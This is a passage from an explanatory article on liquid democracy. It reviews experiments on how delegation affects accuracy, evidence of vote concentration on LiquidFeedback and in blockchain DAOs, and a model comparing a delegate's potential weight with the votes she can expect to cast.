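The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy was more likely overall than direct voting to produce the correct answer. Mooers and colleagues point out that the experiments provided few data points and that the improvement was not statistically significant.

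The two sets of experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, delegation mostly moved votes towards more competent people but did not reliably beat a plain majority. The experiments differ mainly in how widely votes could spread. Mooers and colleagues allowed only a fifth of each group to receive votes, so every delegation added to the weight of a few people. In Berinsky and colleagues' groups, anyone could be a delegate, and members could pick different people for different topics.

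The tasks also differed in what a delegator gave up. In the box experiment, every message was at least as good as a guess, and its errors were independent of everyone else's, so each delegated vote meant losing some information. A member who knows nothing about a topic loses little by delegating. People may also find it easier to say which topics they know than how well they see moving dots. In the dot experiment, a participant's actual accuracy hardly predicted whether she would delegate.

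### LiquidFeedback and the German Pirate Party

Outside the laboratory, the best-known test of liquid democracy began in 2010, when the German Pirate Party adopted a platform called LiquidFeedback. One member, a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg, collected so many delegations that his "vote was like a decree", according to the magazine *Der Spiegel*.

He was an extreme case of a general pattern. Li and Pournaras cite a study of LiquidFeedback which found that a few members held a large share of the delegations, and that this concentration increased over time. Members could see one another's delegations, which Li and Pournaras think contributes to the concentration. They cite randomised experiments in other settings where visible popularity attracted more support.

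According to *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026), delegated weight on LiquidFeedback increases a member's influence in the final vote and also earlier, when the group discusses a proposal and settles which options to vote on. A popular delegate may therefore shape a decision before anyone votes.

None of this shows how often one delegate changed a result. A delegate with a thousand votes who always sides with the majority changes nothing, while one with fifty can decide a close vote. To measure how often delegates changed results, a researcher would have to recount each decision with equal weights and see whether a different option won.

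### Blockchain organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, now use liquid democracy with much larger sums at stake. They run mostly on computer code and have no central management. Members usually vote with tradable tokens, one vote per token, and many DAOs let holders delegate those votes. In a 2024 paper, Hall and Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs that use liquid democracy. Mooers and colleagues note that several such organisations control billions of dollars.

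Few token holders vote. Strnad gives three reasons why staying away might be sensible. Someone with a small holding gains little by studying a proposal, and her vote is very unlikely to decide the result. Many investors also hold tokens in too many projects to follow them all. Delegation could help with all three, because a holder can appoint someone better informed once and then leave the voting to them.

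A handful of people often control a DAO. Strnad cites a 2023 study by Feichtinger and colleagues of 21 DAOs, including many of the most prominent. In 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or fewer than ten delegates held more than half the voting rights. Another 2023 study of 50 DAOs found similar concentration and low participation. In November 2026, Li and Pournaras still described a small group of delegates as controlling the vast majority of votes.

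These figures don't show that delegation caused the concentration. With one vote per token, somebody who buys 30% of the tokens has 30% of the votes before anyone delegates. Delegation could even spread power, if many small holders who would otherwise not vote chose delegates able to counter the largest investors. To separate the effect of delegation from that of token ownership, a researcher would have to compare how votes were distributed before and after delegation.

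Concentrated voting weight also attracts people who want to buy it. Li and Pournaras report that on Arbitrum, a blockchain network with its own DAO, anyone can openly pay for delegated votes on a single proposal. Choosing a competent delegate therefore doesn't guarantee that the vote will reflect good judgement.

Hall concludes in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* that liquid democracy has potential but needs the right infrastructure, incentives and culture to succeed. The article was published by a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies.

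### Votes held and votes cast

Grossi and Nitsche argue that counting delegations exaggerates delegates' power. In LiquidFeedback, a delegation applies only when the member does not vote herself. Members can name one delegate for everything, another for a policy area and a third for a single issue, and the most specific choice applies. A delegate with a thousand delegations therefore casts a thousand extra votes only if none of those members votes herself.

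Grossi and Nitsche call the total count potential weight, and compare it with the number of votes a delegate can expect to cast when she takes part. Suppose that each member votes in person with probability v. A vote that starts d steps away reaches the delegate only if its owner and everybody in between stay away, which happens with probability (1 − v)^d. Adding up all the members who might pass votes to her gives

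expected votes = 1 + Σ (1 − v)^d.

In their example, the delegations of 10,000 members all lead to one person, so her potential weight is 10,001. Each member votes in person half the time. If the delegations form a single chain, the nearest member contributes half a vote on average, the next a quarter and so on, so the delegate can expect to cast about two votes. If all 10,000 delegate to her directly, in a star, she can expect to cast 5,001.

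Long chains are therefore much less dangerous than their length suggests. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that limiting them could backfire, because members who couldn't pass votes through a trusted colleague might delegate directly to a prominent figure, turning chains into stars. They offer no data on whether members would do this.

The argument gives less comfort about the star. On average, 5,000 members vote for themselves and the delegate casts the other 5,001 votes, so she holds half the total and gets her way unless nearly everyone else opposes her. The correction also shrinks when fewer members vote in person:

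| Share of members who vote in person | Expected votes at the end of the chain | Expected votes at the centre of the star |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,001 |
| 10% | 10 | 9,001 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,901 |

In organisations where hardly anyone votes, such as most DAOs, a delegate will cast about as many votes as they have direct delegations. The calculation also assumes that every member is equally likely to vote, as Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge. If people delegate because they rarely vote, their delegates will cast more votes than average turnout would imply.

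This is a reason to interpret records from real platforms cautiously. It doesn't weaken the theorems about liquid democracy in the earlier sections, because those count only the delegations of people who don't vote.

### Decisions without a right answer

Researchers can learn very little about accuracy from records of real use, because most of the decisions had no known right answer. A party's choice of policy depends on what its members want as well as on what they know. A member may delegate to someone who shares her values, without considering competence in this theory's sense. Strnad notes that philosophers dispute whether political and moral questions have correct answers.

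Some organisational decisions come closer to the theory. Strnad suggests that certain technical questions plausibly have a correct answer, and that the right decision in a DAO run for economic ends is arguably the one that maximises the market price of its tokens. But nobody sees what the price would have been under the option that lost, so even a long record of prices can't show how often the voters chose correctly.

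A record of delegations also doesn't show how the same people would have voted if they couldn't delegate. To find this out, Berinsky and colleagues asked delegators for their own answers afterwards. An organisation could do the same for forecasts and other questions whose answers will later be known, and then compare the vote counts with and without delegation.
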